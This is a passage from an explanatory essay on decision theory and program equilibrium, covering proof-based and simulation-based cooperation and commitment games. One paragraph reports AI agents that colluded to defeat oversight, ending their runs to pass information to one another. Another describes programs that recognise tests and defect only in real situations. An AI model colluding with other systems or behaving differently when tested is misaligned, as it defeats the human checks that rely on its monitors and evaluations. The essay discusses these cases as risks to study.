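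½(1 − x) − ¼ · x = ½ − 3x/4

to her, so her highest price is 67p. If she is "psychologically" selfish, she also cares about whichever identical copy exists after heads. She then counts the full ½ · x as a loss, which brings her price down to 50p. Armstrong suspects that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents who could change their definition of it would have reason to do so.

| What each copy cares about | Highest price for the coupon |
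|---|---|
| Total welfare | 67p |
| Average welfare of the copies | 50p |
| Her own body only | 67p |
| Herself, or whichever identical copy exists after heads | 50p |

The price also depends on whose welfare is averaged. If the world contains ten other people and the copies care about everyone's average welfare, the highest price they will pay rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches 67p as the number of other people grows. An observer might conclude from the bets that the copies had changed their minds about the coin, when they had only changed whose welfare they included in the average.

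These differences become extreme when the possible populations differ enormously in size. In Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher puzzle, a philosopher bets at odds of a trillion trillion to one that the universe is the larger of two possible sizes, because it would contain that many times more philosophers like him. On Armstrong's account, a philosopher who cares about everyone's total welfare should accept the bet, since all his copies would win with him, while one who is selfish in the psychological sense should bet at even odds.

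Armstrong's argument for total and average welfare assumes that an agent can commit her later selves to a decision. If the copies have no earlier self, he also assumes that how they came to exist shouldn't affect what they do. For selfish copies, he must also assume that agents facing the same linked decisions, with the same payoffs, will choose alike. He admits that a causal decision theorist, who counts only what her own choice brings about, could reject this.

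### Beliefs that make themselves true

Armstrong uses "linkings" to extend the theory to agents who aren't identical. A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will both do the same thing". It is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities.

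When Ann and Ben choose their policies in the burning building example, each expects 45 if both are rescuers and 0 if neither is. If they believe that they will choose alike, each compares 45 with 0 and becomes a rescuer, so the belief is true. If they believe that they will choose differently, each expects −5 from being a rescuer and 50 from never rescuing. Both therefore refuse, which makes the belief false.

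In the boat, the two copies need to choose differently, but believing the linking "we will choose differently" doesn't make it true. A selfish copy who believed it would infer that the other will stay if she boards, so both would board. If the copies want one of them to survive and don't care which, the linking makes boarding and staying look equally good, and identical copies will break the tie in the same way. A linking that mentions room colours, such as "red boards and blue stays", can work, but so can its reverse. Once selfish copies know their colours, each prefers the version that saves her. Armstrong recognises this kind of problem but leaves it out of his theory, which he says is incomplete without an agreed way to divide the gains.

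### Is symmetry enough?

If Ann and Ben were exact copies with the same information, they could not choose different policies. Either could then treat the choice as one between 45, if both are rescuers, and 0, if neither is. The objection is that Ann's decision doesn't cause Ben's, even if he is a perfect copy. Whatever he decides, she gets 5 more by never rescuing than by being a rescuer.

*On Functional Decision Theory* takes a similar position on a puzzle with two transparent boxes. One box contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the other only if it foresaw that you would leave the $1,000 behind. The paper argues that taking both boxes is rational because it is certain to bring $1,000 more than taking only the other box. It accepts that most people who take both will get only $1,000, while almost all who take one will get $1 million.

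For exact copies, the critic's comparison includes an outcome that can't occur, in which Ann refuses and her copy doesn't. He could answer that people can't deliberate without considering acts they won't perform. Symmetry can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept that the copies will do the same thing. They disagree about whether Ann should hold her copy's choice fixed while she considers changing her own.

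Being in similar positions justifies much less. Agnetha and Benny face the same payoffs but could still run to different rooms. As with updateless choice, being a rescuer is worthwhile only if Ben is over 10 percentage points more likely to be one when Ann is than when she isn't. If two strangers choose independently, their choices aren't correlated, even if they match half the time by chance. Even if both have heard the argument for superrational cooperation, one may be persuaded by it while the other sees a chance to exploit someone who is.

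Ann also cannot rely on a linking just because it is self-confirming. Armstrong notes that causal decision theory's assumption that the two agents decide independently can be self-confirming too. If Ann and Ben both believe it, both refuse, and neither has any evidence that the belief was wrong. If only Ann adopts the linking "we will choose alike", she becomes a rescuer and expects −5, while Ben expects 50. She therefore needs evidence about how Ben decides before she treats his choice as tied to hers.

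## Programs that read each other before and after the role draw

The best evidence about how Ben decides would be the procedure he uses. People cannot hand each other their procedures, but they can let computer programs act for them and publish the code. Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a program, and each program receives the text of the other before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither designer would gain by submitting a different one. If the programs are π₁ and π₂, and U₁(π₁, π₂) is what the first designer gets when they run on each other's text, the condition for the first designer is

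U₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ U₁(π, π₂) for every program π

and a matching condition applies to the second. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain that it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which people choose programs instead of actions.

Assume for now that, in the burning-building example, Ann and Ben submit their programs before the draw and cannot change them afterwards. A cooperating agent who ends up outside rescues the other. As before, each expects 45 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that agent expects −5 and the other expects 50.

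### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest program that can secure cooperation compares texts:

```
if the other program's text is identical to this one:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

If Ann and Ben both submit this program, each expects 45. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program never rescues him and he expects 0 at best, so neither gains by changing. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, trace the program back to the 1980s, well before Tennenholtz's paper.

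The equilibrium is easy to break. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that one extra space would be enough, as would rewording the same rule as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Two people who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but their programs may also need to do other things. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Each values a dollar spent by either fund on global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If both spend locally, each gets 30,000 units, and if both spend on the climate, each gets 40,000. The funds' programs may need different code because their causes differ, so the texts might never match even if both funds wanted to cooperate.

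### Cooperating when there is a proof

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a program called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". It uses a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, to search for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

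The outcome is less clear when DUPOC meets another DUPOC. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require a proof that the other has a proof, and so on without end. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, avoids this regress. It states that if a system proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "φ has a proof in the system", then it also proves φ.

The argument uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then φ." Logicians can build such a sentence in arithmetic, so the system proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Suppose the system also proves □φ → φ.

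1. A proof of ψ gives a proof of □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. A proof of ψ also gives a proof of □ψ, because checking a proof is mechanical, and one can write out the check as a proof.
3. Together these give a proof of φ. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption it proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ.
5. That is equivalent to ψ, so the system proves ψ.
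6. Since ψ has a proof, the system proves □ψ, as in step 2.
7. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, it proves φ.

Let A be the statement that Ann's program cooperates and B the statement that Ben's does. If both programs are versions of DUPOC, A is true exactly when B has a proof, and B is true exactly when A has one. If "A and B" has a proof, then A and B each have one, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The system can prove from the code alone that if "A and B" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" therefore has a proof, so both programs cooperate.

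The argument holds even if the two texts differ, for example by an extra space. Mihály Bárász and colleagues used this approach in 2014 for programs with unlimited time and memory.

### Searches that have to stop

A search without a limit never ends if there is no proof to find. DUPOC(k) therefore considers only proofs of at most k characters, and it isn't obvious that the proof it needs will fit. Andrew Critch addressed this in 2019 with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let φ[k] be a statement about a number k, and let □ₖ mean "has a proof of at most k characters". If the system proves that

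□ₖφ[k] → φ[k]

for every k above some value, then φ[k] has a proof of at most k characters whenever k is large enough.

The proof can fit because the search doesn't have to be written out in it. It has to include k, which takes roughly as many symbols as k has digits, and checks of some proofs that are very short compared with k. Critch assumed that the length of such a check grows in proportion to the length of the proof being checked. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a theorem that allows the check to grow much faster, as a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that this is still good enough. They verified their results in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. The code has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents, and about 96,000 of the lines are for this one theorem.

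A designer would still not know which k to choose, because the theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value. The searches would also take far too long. Duclaux and colleagues therefore work out what each program does by proving theorems about it.

Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other program will defect. Surprisingly, when k is large, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, because the same argument that makes cooperation provable for DUPOC makes defection provable for CUPOD. When k is only 10, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove that the program will defect.

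Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues answered this by noticing that CUPOD is DUPOC with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. The same swap turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other, so the two programs must do opposite things. Since nobody can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects. With the building's payoffs, Ann's first, and a large k, the outcomes are:

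| | Ben never rescues | Ben always rescues | Ben submits DUPOC | Ben submits CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann never rescues | 0, 0 | 50, −5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ann always rescues | −5, 50 | 45, 45 | 45, 45 | 45, 45 |
| Ann submits DUPOC | 0, 0 | 45, 45 | 45, 45 | 50, −5 |
| Ann submits CUPOD | 0, 0 | 45, 45 | −5, 50 | 0, 0 |

The outcome of some pairings is still unknown. Suppose a program cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, and before deciding it searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD. Against DUPOC, that search fails and the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC must prove that the search fails, and that proof may exceed the search limit. If it does, DUPOC defects. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an open question in logic about how long a system's proofs of its own consistency must be.

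### What the folk theorem allows

Programs can sustain many outcomes besides full cooperation. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that players in any two-person game can reach every feasible and individually rational combination of payoffs by making conditional commitments. A combination is feasible if the players could produce it by coordinating their actions, using random draws if necessary. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what they could secure whatever the other did. No equilibrium can give a player less, because that player could switch to a program that secures this amount while ignoring the other player's program.

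A simple way to reach a given outcome is for each program to do its part if the other is the program they agreed on. If it isn't, the program does whatever keeps the other player down to the amount they can secure. Nobody then gains by submitting something else. The commitments are also voluntary in the model of Kalai and colleagues, since each player can still choose to play the original game without one. (*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) and *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extend the result to players with private information.)

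Before the draw, Ann and Ben can each guarantee at least 0 by never rescuing. Let r be the chance that Ann's program goes in if she is outside, and s the same chance for Ben's. Ann expects 50s − 5r, and Ben expects 50r − 5s. The theorem allows any r and s that leave both with at least 0, including full cooperation, where r and s are both 1. If Ben's program always goes in and Ann's goes in one time in ten, Ann expects 49.5 and Ben expects 0, but he can't do better by changing his program.

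This flexibility helps when the draw is unfair. Ann refuses a pact of mutual rescue if she has only a 1 in 20 chance of being trapped. But her program could toss a coin and rescue Ben only on heads, while Ben's program always rescues her. Ann's expected payoff is then 0.25 and Ben's is 47. Two people could make the same deal in words, but Ben would have to trust Ann to toss the coin honestly, whereas with programs he can read the code that tosses it.

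### The building after the draw

The following result for the building is derived from the folk theorem, but Kalai and colleagues do not report it. Suppose Ann and Ben submit their programs after the draw has put Ann outside. Ann's program can read Ben's, but Ben is trapped and has nothing to offer or withhold. If her program goes in with probability r, her expected payoff is −10r and his is 100r. She can secure 0 with a program that always stays outside, so r must be 0 in every equilibrium, and Ann never rescues Ben even though the programs can read each other.

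As before, payments would change this. Ben's program could commit to transfer anything from 10 to 100 to Ann if hers goes in.

### The building before the draw

Now suppose Ann and Ben submit their programs before the draw, and nobody can change them afterwards. A program that rescues if the other program would rescue in its place looks like this:

```
Rescuer(k), given the text of the other program:
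    if inside the building:
        wait
    if outside:
        search every proof of at most k characters for
            "with the roles reversed, the other program
             would go in for this one"
        if the search finds a proof, go in
        otherwise, stay outside
```

Suppose both agents submit Rescuer(k) with the same k. Let R[k] be the statement "Rescuer(k) goes in when it is outside and another copy of Rescuer(k) is inside".

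1. Suppose R[k] has a proof of at most k characters. The copy outside is searching for exactly this statement, because the other program is also Rescuer(k). It finds the proof and goes in, so R[k] is true.
2. This reasoning uses only the text of the program and works for any k, so the system proves □ₖR[k] → R[k] for every k.
3. By Critch's theorem, R[k] has a proof of at most k characters if k is large enough.
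4. Whichever copy the draw puts outside therefore finds a proof and goes in, so each agent expects 45, as under the original pact.

The same proof works for both copies because R[k] describes what the program does in a role and doesn't mention Ann or Ben. The proof also doesn't depend on how the draw turns out.

Ben can't do better by switching to another program. If his program would not rescue Ann, there is no proof that it would, so her program doesn't rescue him when he is trapped, and he expects at most 0. If his program would rescue her, he expects 45 if her program finds a proof of this and −5 if it doesn't. Both using Rescuer(k) is therefore an equilibrium.

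Ann needs only a program that others can read and some assurance that this program will control her actions when the fire starts, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximiser needs a disposition that others can recognise.

### If Ann can rewrite her code

Suppose Ann can edit her program after the draw. She is outside and her program is about to go in, so she replaces it with one that stays outside and avoids losing 10. Ben cannot respond, because his program could only have withheld a rescue, and he is the one who needs rescuing. R[k] is still true of the program Ann submitted, but that program no longer controls what happens. If both agents can edit their code, nobody goes in and each expects 0. If only Ben can, he expects 50 and Ann expects −5.

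Duclaux and colleagues say that players have "undetectable deviations" if each can make their program do anything without changing what the other program observes. They prove that, in this case, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which nobody randomises, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. An edit that Ann makes after her code is last read is undetectable in this sense. Letting programs read each other therefore adds no new pure outcomes, and the players are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

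The lock doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose each program stays locked with probability s, and its owner switches to staying outside whenever she can. If both still submit Rescuer(k) despite this risk, each expects 45s, or 22.5 if the lock holds half the time. An updateless Ann would not rewrite her program even if she could, but Ben would have to know this about her, and he couldn't learn it by reading her program.

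### Too many ways to share the seat

Suppose the agents in the boat example know who can swim, and each program names a probability p that the non-swimmer gets the seat. If the programs name the same p, they hold that lottery, and otherwise the boat leaves empty. The non-swimmer expects 100p and the swimmer 20(1 − p), so every p from 0 to 1 gives each of them at least 0, the most either can guarantee itself. The folk theorem therefore permits every such p, including Harsanyi's answer (p = 1), the Nash solution (½) and equal expected utilities (1/6).

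Each agent would like to submit the program that suits them best. Programs that require different lotteries leave the boat empty, even though reading each other's code reveals the disagreement. The agents in the commitment race who disagreed about what was fair had the same problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn more generally that when a game has several good equilibria, each player may pick one that is slightly better for them, and the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor good for anyone.

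The choice is easier if Ann and Ben submit their programs before the draw. If the rule refers only to who can swim, each expects 10 + 40p. All values of p are still possible in equilibrium, including p = 0, which gives each only 10, but both agents now prefer p = 1. They can still disagree about rules that mention names. If the seat always goes to Ann, whether or not she can swim, she expects 60 and Ben expects 0, and the theorem permits that too. Exact copies of one program can't follow this rule unless something tells them which one acts for Ann.

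Timing matters even more if the swimmer can take the seat when there is no agreement. After the draw, the swimmer can secure 20 this way, and only p = 0 gives the swimmer that much. Before the draw, each agent can secure only 10, because it has an even chance of being the swimmer. Every p is worth at least 10 to each agent at that point, and p = 1 is worth 50. As in the building, agents who can commit to a program before the draw can make agreements that one of them would refuse afterward.

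### Seeing only part of the other program

Few agents will be able to read all of each other's code. A company may let outsiders question its AI model without showing them how it works inside, or two models may have no information about each other except that they belong to the same family. Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information programs need about each other to cooperate. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. The game has no role draw, and both programs act at the same time from identical positions.

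The researchers started with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. Everyone cooperates in the first group and defects in the second. In the third, players randomise among three programs, and both cooperate with probability 11/18. Every equilibrium with full cooperation gives DUPOC a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them.

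They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population that started from a random mix of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. When they added two more programs, 97.5 per cent did. This is more encouraging than earlier results that Conitzer and Oesterheld cite, in which standard learning algorithms playing program games settled on mutual defection. One likely reason for the difference is that the populations included DUPOC from the start, whereas a learning algorithm has to discover something like it.

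In the experiments on partial transparency, each program received only a signal about its opponent. The transparency level t measures how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the signal removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with, and its level of caution set that threshold. The researchers tested 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. One set of signals was based on how similarly programs behave, and another on how similar their code is.

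Cooperation appeared suddenly as t increased. With signals about behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, both players defected in every equilibrium at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48, there was an equilibrium with full cooperation, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was t = 0.14 for signals about behaviour and t = 0.07 for signals about code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

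These thresholds depend on the eight programs and the payoffs, so they are not estimates for the burning building case. That case is also a prisoner's dilemma before the draw, and partial transparency might help there in much the same way. It can't help after the draw, because however much Ben's program learns, it has nothing to withhold from Ann's.

The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing a program deters cheating only if the program can't tell a test from a real situation. Suppose Ben watches Ann's program in a hundred practice fires, and it enters the building every time. If the program can recognise a practice fire, it can still stay outside when the fire is real.

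Duclaux and colleagues regard this kind of cooperation mainly as a danger. Some AI safety proposals rely on one system to check or argue against another, and collusion between the systems could defeat that purpose. As motivation, Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, some of which ended their own runs to get information for others. The experiments don't show that those agents cooperated because they could predict each other. But if transparency helps such systems collude, their designers may want to limit what the systems can learn about one another.

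### Strategies in plain language

Formal proofs have not been much use in competitions. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. In a later tournament that Filan entered, many programs just looked for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you", even though a program containing that string could still defect.

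Language models can also read programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), by Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner, studies them as players that write programs and analyse those of their opponents. Glass argues that if a program sends its opponent's code to a language model and acts on the summary, the program hardly matters. In his game, each player therefore submits a short document in ordinary English instead of a program, and a language model determines what the document implies when its author meets a particular opponent.

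One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can share them equally or take everything. The other has no choice, like the person trapped in the fire. The utility of v units is ln(1 + v), so sharing lowers the dictator's utility by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about 3.43. The ratio is roughly 5 to 1, the same as for the seat in the boat. Players submit their documents before they have roles, and each then plays both roles against every document, including a copy of its own. Glass notes that the results also hold for the expected payoff of a single round picked at random, which makes his game equivalent to submitting code before a fair role draw.

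Claude Opus 4.6 made all 81 decisions among nine strategies. A strategy called Mirror scored highest. It shares if and only if the recipient, as dictator, would share with it. This rule is the building program in words. The table gives the top three and bottom two scores.

| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who are too generous | 59.01 |
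| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

Selfish did worst because every strategy except Generous took from it in return. But a population in which everyone always takes is still an equilibrium, like the pair of programs that never rescue, because no single agent gains by switching to another of the nine strategies.

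Two copies of Mirror face the same circularity as two copies of DUPOC. "I share because you would" is consistent, but so is "I take because you would". No theorem resolves this for Mirror, as Löb's theorem does for DUPOC. The language model chose sharing, and its explanation in a related case was that reciprocal strategies are cooperative by nature. When Glass repeated the tournament with two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol matched 79 of the 81 original decisions and Claude Fable 5 matched 78. So the result doesn't depend on one model, but it does depend on models interpreting an ambiguous promise charitably.

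It also depends on players being bound by their documents. The language model works out each decision from the text, so an author who turns out to be the dictator cannot reconsider. If she could, taking would raise her payoff by 0.68, whoever the recipient was. If authors wrote their documents after learning their roles, a selfish dictator would write "I always take".

Glass's game also has an equilibrium selection problem. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, because unconditional sharing rewards selfish players. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Both share with ordinary cooperators but take from each other. Glass simulated how populations would change if authors strongly favoured strategies with higher payoffs, starting from 2,000 random mixes. In about 80 per cent of runs, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and a similar strategy ended up with equal shares, and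 Generous almost died out. In the other 20 per cent, Chivalry survived and protected Generous, while Cooperation coalition nearly disappeared. Average welfare differed by only 0.3 per cent between the two outcomes, far less than strategies lose by punishing each other over whether to take from Generous.

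## Programs with private information and programs that may be simulated

Two programs that can read each other's code may still lack information that matters. Ann may have seen a forecast of who will be trapped, and Ben's program can't learn that forecast from her program's code. If other programs can simulate hers, it may also be unable to distinguish a real fire from a simulated one.

### When only Ann knows the odds

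Suppose that only Ann knows the odds. As before, she refuses the pact of mutual rescue if her chance of being trapped is only 5 per cent. If Ben understands why she refused, he can infer that he is 95 per cent likely to be the one in the fire. The pact would then be worth 94.5 to him, but Ann will not sign it.

Signing can reveal just as much. Suppose Ben knows that Ann has seen a forecast, equally likely to put her chance of needing rescue at 5 or 95 per cent. If she signed in both cases, the pact would be worth 45 to him on average. But she is willing to sign only when the forecast is 95 per cent, and he would then almost certainly be the rescuer and would expect −4.5. Her willingness is therefore a reason for him to refuse, so they make no pact under either forecast.

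They can do better with the coin-toss deal from the previous section, in which Ann's program goes in only on heads and Ben's always goes in. The deal still gives Ann a small gain if her risk is 5 per cent, and it is worth 94.75 to her if her risk is 95 per cent. She submits the program in both cases, so Ben can't infer her risk from her choice. He expects 47 in the first case and −7 in the second, an average of 20, so he agrees too.

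### Forges's two conditions

In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, the economist Françoise Forges studied games in which players learn their private information, called their type, before they make conditional commitments. She proved that the payoffs players can reach in equilibrium are exactly the feasible ones that satisfy two conditions.

The payoffs must be interim individually rational, meaning that whatever a player has privately learned, she expects at least as much as she could secure if the others tried to minimize her payoff. The others have to punish her without knowing her type, and she has to respond without knowing theirs. In the building example, the worst Ben's program can do to Ann is never rescue her, which leaves her with 0. Full mutual rescue fails this condition because it gives her −4.5 when her risk is low, but the coin-toss deal satisfies it. Ben's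 expected payoff is an average over what Ann might know, so he can accept a deal that gives him −7 in one case.

The payoffs must also be incentive compatible. Forges and Serrano (2011), in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, give the standard definition. Let U(s | t) be what a player of type t expects if she pretends to be type s while everyone else is honest. Then

U(t | t) ≥ U(s | t) for every pair of types s and t

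Commitments don't remove this condition. Ann could submit one program when her risk is low and another when it is high, and Ben's program could respond differently to each. But nothing stops her from submitting the low-risk program when her risk is high.

The condition is especially restrictive in the boat example with separate coin flips, where the need rule was worth 40 to each agent beforehand and a plain toss was worth 30. Swimmers and non-swimmers both want the seat, so if one claim about swimming gives a better chance of getting it, everyone will make that claim. An incentive-compatible rule therefore can't make a person's chance of getting the seat depend on what they say, and the two agents can't average more than 30.

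Forges and Serrano note that players don't need to satisfy this condition if someone can verify the truth afterwards. For example, Ann's and Ben's programs could heavily penalize anyone who claimed the seat by saying they couldn't swim and later swam ashore.

Whether an agreement holds also depends on when the players must approve it. Forges, Horst and Salomon, in *Feasibility and individual rationality in two-person Bayesian games*, study games in which one informed player sends a signal and both players must then approve the outcome. They found that, without further assumptions, a solution may not exist. Similarly, Ben would withdraw from the coin-toss deal if he could do so after learning that Ann's risk was 95 per cent, because he would then expect −7.

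### Disclosing a secret only to the right program

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give each player a device that controls both what the player does and whom it tells about the player's type. The devices can't lie, so a player can only reveal the truth or keep quiet. In the equilibrium they construct, each device follows this rule:

- If every other player has submitted the agreed device, reveal the type to all of them and carry out the agreed plan.
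- If someone has submitted a different device, reveal nothing to that player, and join the others in punishing them.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that players can reach every feasible and interim individually rational payoff in this way. The payoffs need not be incentive compatible, because the plan depends on types that the devices have verified. A player can't benefit from pretending to have a different type, even if she wishes she had it. In the boat example, the need rule gives a swimmer an expected 5, which is better than the 0 from a boat that leaves empty. The agents can therefore use the need rule and get 40 each instead of 30.

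The punishing players hide their types from the offender, who might use that knowledge to escape the punishment. They still share their types with one another because they may need this information to coordinate.

In many situations, players could manage without such a device if they could prove what they know. A non-swimmer who can prove it will do so to get the seat, so everyone can assume that anyone who offers no proof can swim. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail when the proof would also reveal something else.

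In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a country offers its neighbour a share of some disputed territory, and they fight if the neighbour refuses. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, and the neighbour wins 60 per cent of the time if its army is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak. A strong neighbour expects 0.5 from war and a weak one expects 0.2. If the first country thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the army is strong, its best offer is 0.2. A strong neighbour rejects this, and the first country's expected payoff from the war is 0.3.

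The strong neighbour could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also find a weak point in its defences. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, which analysed this example earlier, shows that the first country would then offer the neighbour exactly what it could get by fighting, here 0.5, and attack the weak point anyway. If the attack lowered the neighbour's payoff by 0.15, the neighbour would end up with 0.35, so it does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

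A conditional device solves this. The neighbour reveals everything only if the first country has committed to leave the weak point alone and to give a strong neighbour, say, 0.55. Both countries then do better than in the war, since the neighbour gets 0.55 instead of 0.5 and the first country gets 0.45 instead of 0.3. The arrangement isn't incentive compatible, because a weak neighbour would gain by passing as strong, but it can't do so without a strong army to show. If the inspectors could examine the army without finding the weak point, ordinary disclosure would be enough.

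The earlier analysis also covers an auction in which both of two firms pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm privately values the prize at an amount v, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and each bids v²/2. A firm with a value of 0.8 bids 0.32 and wins 80 per cent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.32. With conditional disclosure, the firms could let the one with the higher value win with a tiny bid, and the same firm's expected payoff would be almost 0.64.

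### What disclosure leaves unsolved

Disclosure prevents lying, but agents can still refuse a bad deal. When Ann's risk is 5 per cent, no device will make her agree to the full mutual rescue pact. At best, she can prove her low risk to a program that has already committed to the coin-toss terms. To get the full pact, she has to commit before she sees the forecast, while the pact is still worth 45 to her.

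A more practical problem is that Ben may learn Ann's secrets by reading her code, before her program has decided whether to disclose them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the decision rules in a separate module that others can inspect. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other in full and report only what their devices permit. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents.

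DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough for their framework. Commitments inside a neural network may be hard for outsiders to interpret, particularly if different developers trained the systems without coordinating. Each agent would also need evidence that the code it reads controls the other's behaviour.

Their theorem has another weakness. Like the text-matching program in the previous section, its devices cooperate only with the exact devices that the players agreed on. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton used programs whose cooperation depends on how the other programs behave.

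### Cooperating by simulation

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that runs its opponent instead of comparing texts or searching for proofs:

```
with probability e:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    simulate the other program playing against this one
    do whatever it does in the simulation
```

Without the first two lines, two copies of the program would never finish, because each would simulate the other simulating it, and so on. With them, each run ends the chain with probability e, so a chain contains 1/e runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so the program that simulated it cooperates, and so on up to the real one. Two copies therefore always cooperate, even if the text of one contains an extra space.

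Suppose Ann submits this program and Ben submits one that cooperates with probability x. Ann's program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)x. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 to a lone defector, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 to a lone cooperator, Ann's cooperation adds 2 to Ben's payoff whatever he does, and his own costs him 1. He therefore expects

1 + 2(e + (1 − e)x) − x = 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)x

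If e is below ½, this is highest at x = 1, where Ben gets 2. If e is exactly ½, he gets 2 whatever x is. So he has no reason to switch to another program as long as e is at most ½. If e is above ½, Ann's program cooperates unconditionally so often that he does better by defecting.

For the burning building before the draw, Ben expects

50(e + (1 − e)x) − 5x = 50e + (45 − 50e)x

so rescue is an equilibrium if e is at most 0.9. Ann's program has to copy Ben's at least 10 per cent of the time. This is the same link between their choices that an updateless Ann needed, but here her program creates it by running his.

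A small e protects Ann better against programs that never rescue, since her program will rescue them only with probability e. But it also makes the chain of simulations longer, with an average of 100 runs at e = 0.01.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this program to players with private information. Their version checks whether the other players would disclose their types and carry out the plan, so one run can start several more. If each run started two more and stopped independently 1 per cent of the time, the expected number of runs would almost double at every level. They therefore use a shared random signal that stops all the runs at a given level together.

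The shortcut that ends the simulations leaves a little room for cheating. If the highest possible payoff is u, a player gains at most

u((1 − e)⁻² − 1)

by switching to another program. With u = 100 and e = 0.01, this is about 2. DiGiovanni and Clifton also hide the current level from the programs. A program that knew it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect when its choice was real.

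### Simulating both players together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lets both players watch the same simulation. Suppose a computer simulates Ann's and Ben's programs playing the game once, and shows the result to the real programs before they act. This doesn't help them cooperate if the simulated programs are not shown a simulation themselves. A program that has seen a simulation then knows it is real and that its choice can no longer influence the other's, so it defects.

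In a recursive joint simulation, the simulated players may also watch a simulation, whose players may watch another. Before the players in each layer act, the computer runs a further layer with probability p. Otherwise, they must act immediately. A player that has watched four nested simulations doesn't know whether players in another layer are watching it. Only the real players' actions affect the payoffs, and every player, real or simulated, cares only about its payoff in the real game.

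Suppose that, before the draw in the burning building example, both programs choose to be rescuers unless they have seen someone refuse. Whatever Ann's program has watched, the chance that it is real is 1 − p. If it is real, refusing gains it 5. If it is in a simulation, the players above will see the refusal and refuse too, which costs Ann 45. It should therefore be a rescuer if

5(1 − p) ≤ 45p, so p ≥ 0.1

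In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting gains 1 if the program is real and loses 1 if it isn't, so p must be at least ½. These thresholds match those for Oesterheld's program, with 1 − e in place of p.

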